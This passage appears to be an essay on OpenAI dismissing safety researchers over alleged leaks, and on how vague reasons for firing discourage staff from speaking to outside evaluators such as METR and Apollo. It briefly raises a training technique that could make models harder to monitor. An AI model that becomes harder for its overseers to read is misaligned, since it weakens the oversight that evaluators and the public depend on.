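OpenAI's interest in confidentiality is partly about safety. If the technique in The Information's story makes models more capable and harder to read, every competitor that copies it increases the danger. Pachocki called the story "confused" but was worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A company that cannot trust its staff with secrets will also show less to outside evaluators, because any contact with outsiders could lead to a leak. Dismissing someone who had given away a model's design could therefore be justified even if that person cared deeply about safety.

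Disappearing messages make such cases very hard to judge because they destroy both the evidence of a leak and the evidence that would clear an innocent person. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. OpenAI could reasonably insist on a channel that keeps records, but nobody would use it to tell METR that a manager was wrong if OpenAI's managers could read it at will. The evaluator could hold the records instead, and an outside lawyer could open them only after a specific accusation.

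Most of the evidence that the dismissals silenced colleagues comes from the people OpenAI dismissed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. He and Korbak know many people at OpenAI, but angry or frightened employees are more likely to have contacted them. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly, which could mean that they were frightened, agreed with the company or didn't have the facts.

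In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI. That number is a rough baseline for later petitions. If a similar one next year drew only 100 signatures from a workforce of about the same size, fear would be one plausible reason for the drop.

Vague reasons for a dismissal probably silence people more than the severity of the penalty. Suppose a researcher with no university post would lose $1,375,000 by leaving, and she puts the yearly chance of being dismissed for talking to approved evaluators at 0.5 per cent. Her expected loss is $6,875 a year. After three colleagues lose their jobs for reasons she can't identify, she raises the chance to 5 per cent, which brings the expected loss to $68,750. If the company then explains that the offence was, say, describing an unreleased design to an outsider, she can avoid doing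 that and return to her first estimate. Without an explanation, she can be safe only by avoiding outsiders altogether.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. This request seems easy to grant, and it would also help the company, since clear rules are easier to enforce. The November agreements meet it only partly, by listing the staff Apollo may interview. Researchers who aren't on a list still have to guess what they may say to a friend at METR.

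### What a newcomer learns

If a safety researcher had started at OpenAI on Monday 5 October, she might have heard at orientation that the company welcomes spirited debate and has an anonymous hotline, both of which could be true. At lunch she would have heard that a security guard had taken Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. Until the previous week, his post about being free to criticize OpenAI had been good evidence that a newcomer could do the same.

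She would probably believe what she heard at lunch. Newcomers seem to learn much of their role from role models, including dismissed colleagues, so she could learn to stay away from outsiders without a manager telling her to. If nobody explains what the three did wrong, she may also be stricter with herself than the company would ask her to be.

People learn the opposite when they see dissenters keep their jobs. At Anthropic, a newcomer could see that Evan Hubinger had publicly agreed with Coxon and still led alignment science. She might wonder whether a junior researcher would be treated the same way, since Hubinger would be much harder to replace. A company could address that doubt by introducing newcomers to a junior colleague whose objection had delayed a release and who was later promoted. Looking for such a colleague would be useful to the company even if it found no one.

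Avoiding outsiders may eventually affect what she thinks as well as what she says, because asking them is the easiest way to find out whether 4 odd runs in 100 would alarm anyone else.

The dismissals also complicate the arrangement in which a newcomer leaves dated forecasts with an outside reader. If she meets the reader twice a year to discuss her private estimates of the company's risks, the meetings could easily look like unsanctioned contact. She would need written permission that names the reader, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they may use. The reader should keep a copy, because Balesni says he had authorization too.
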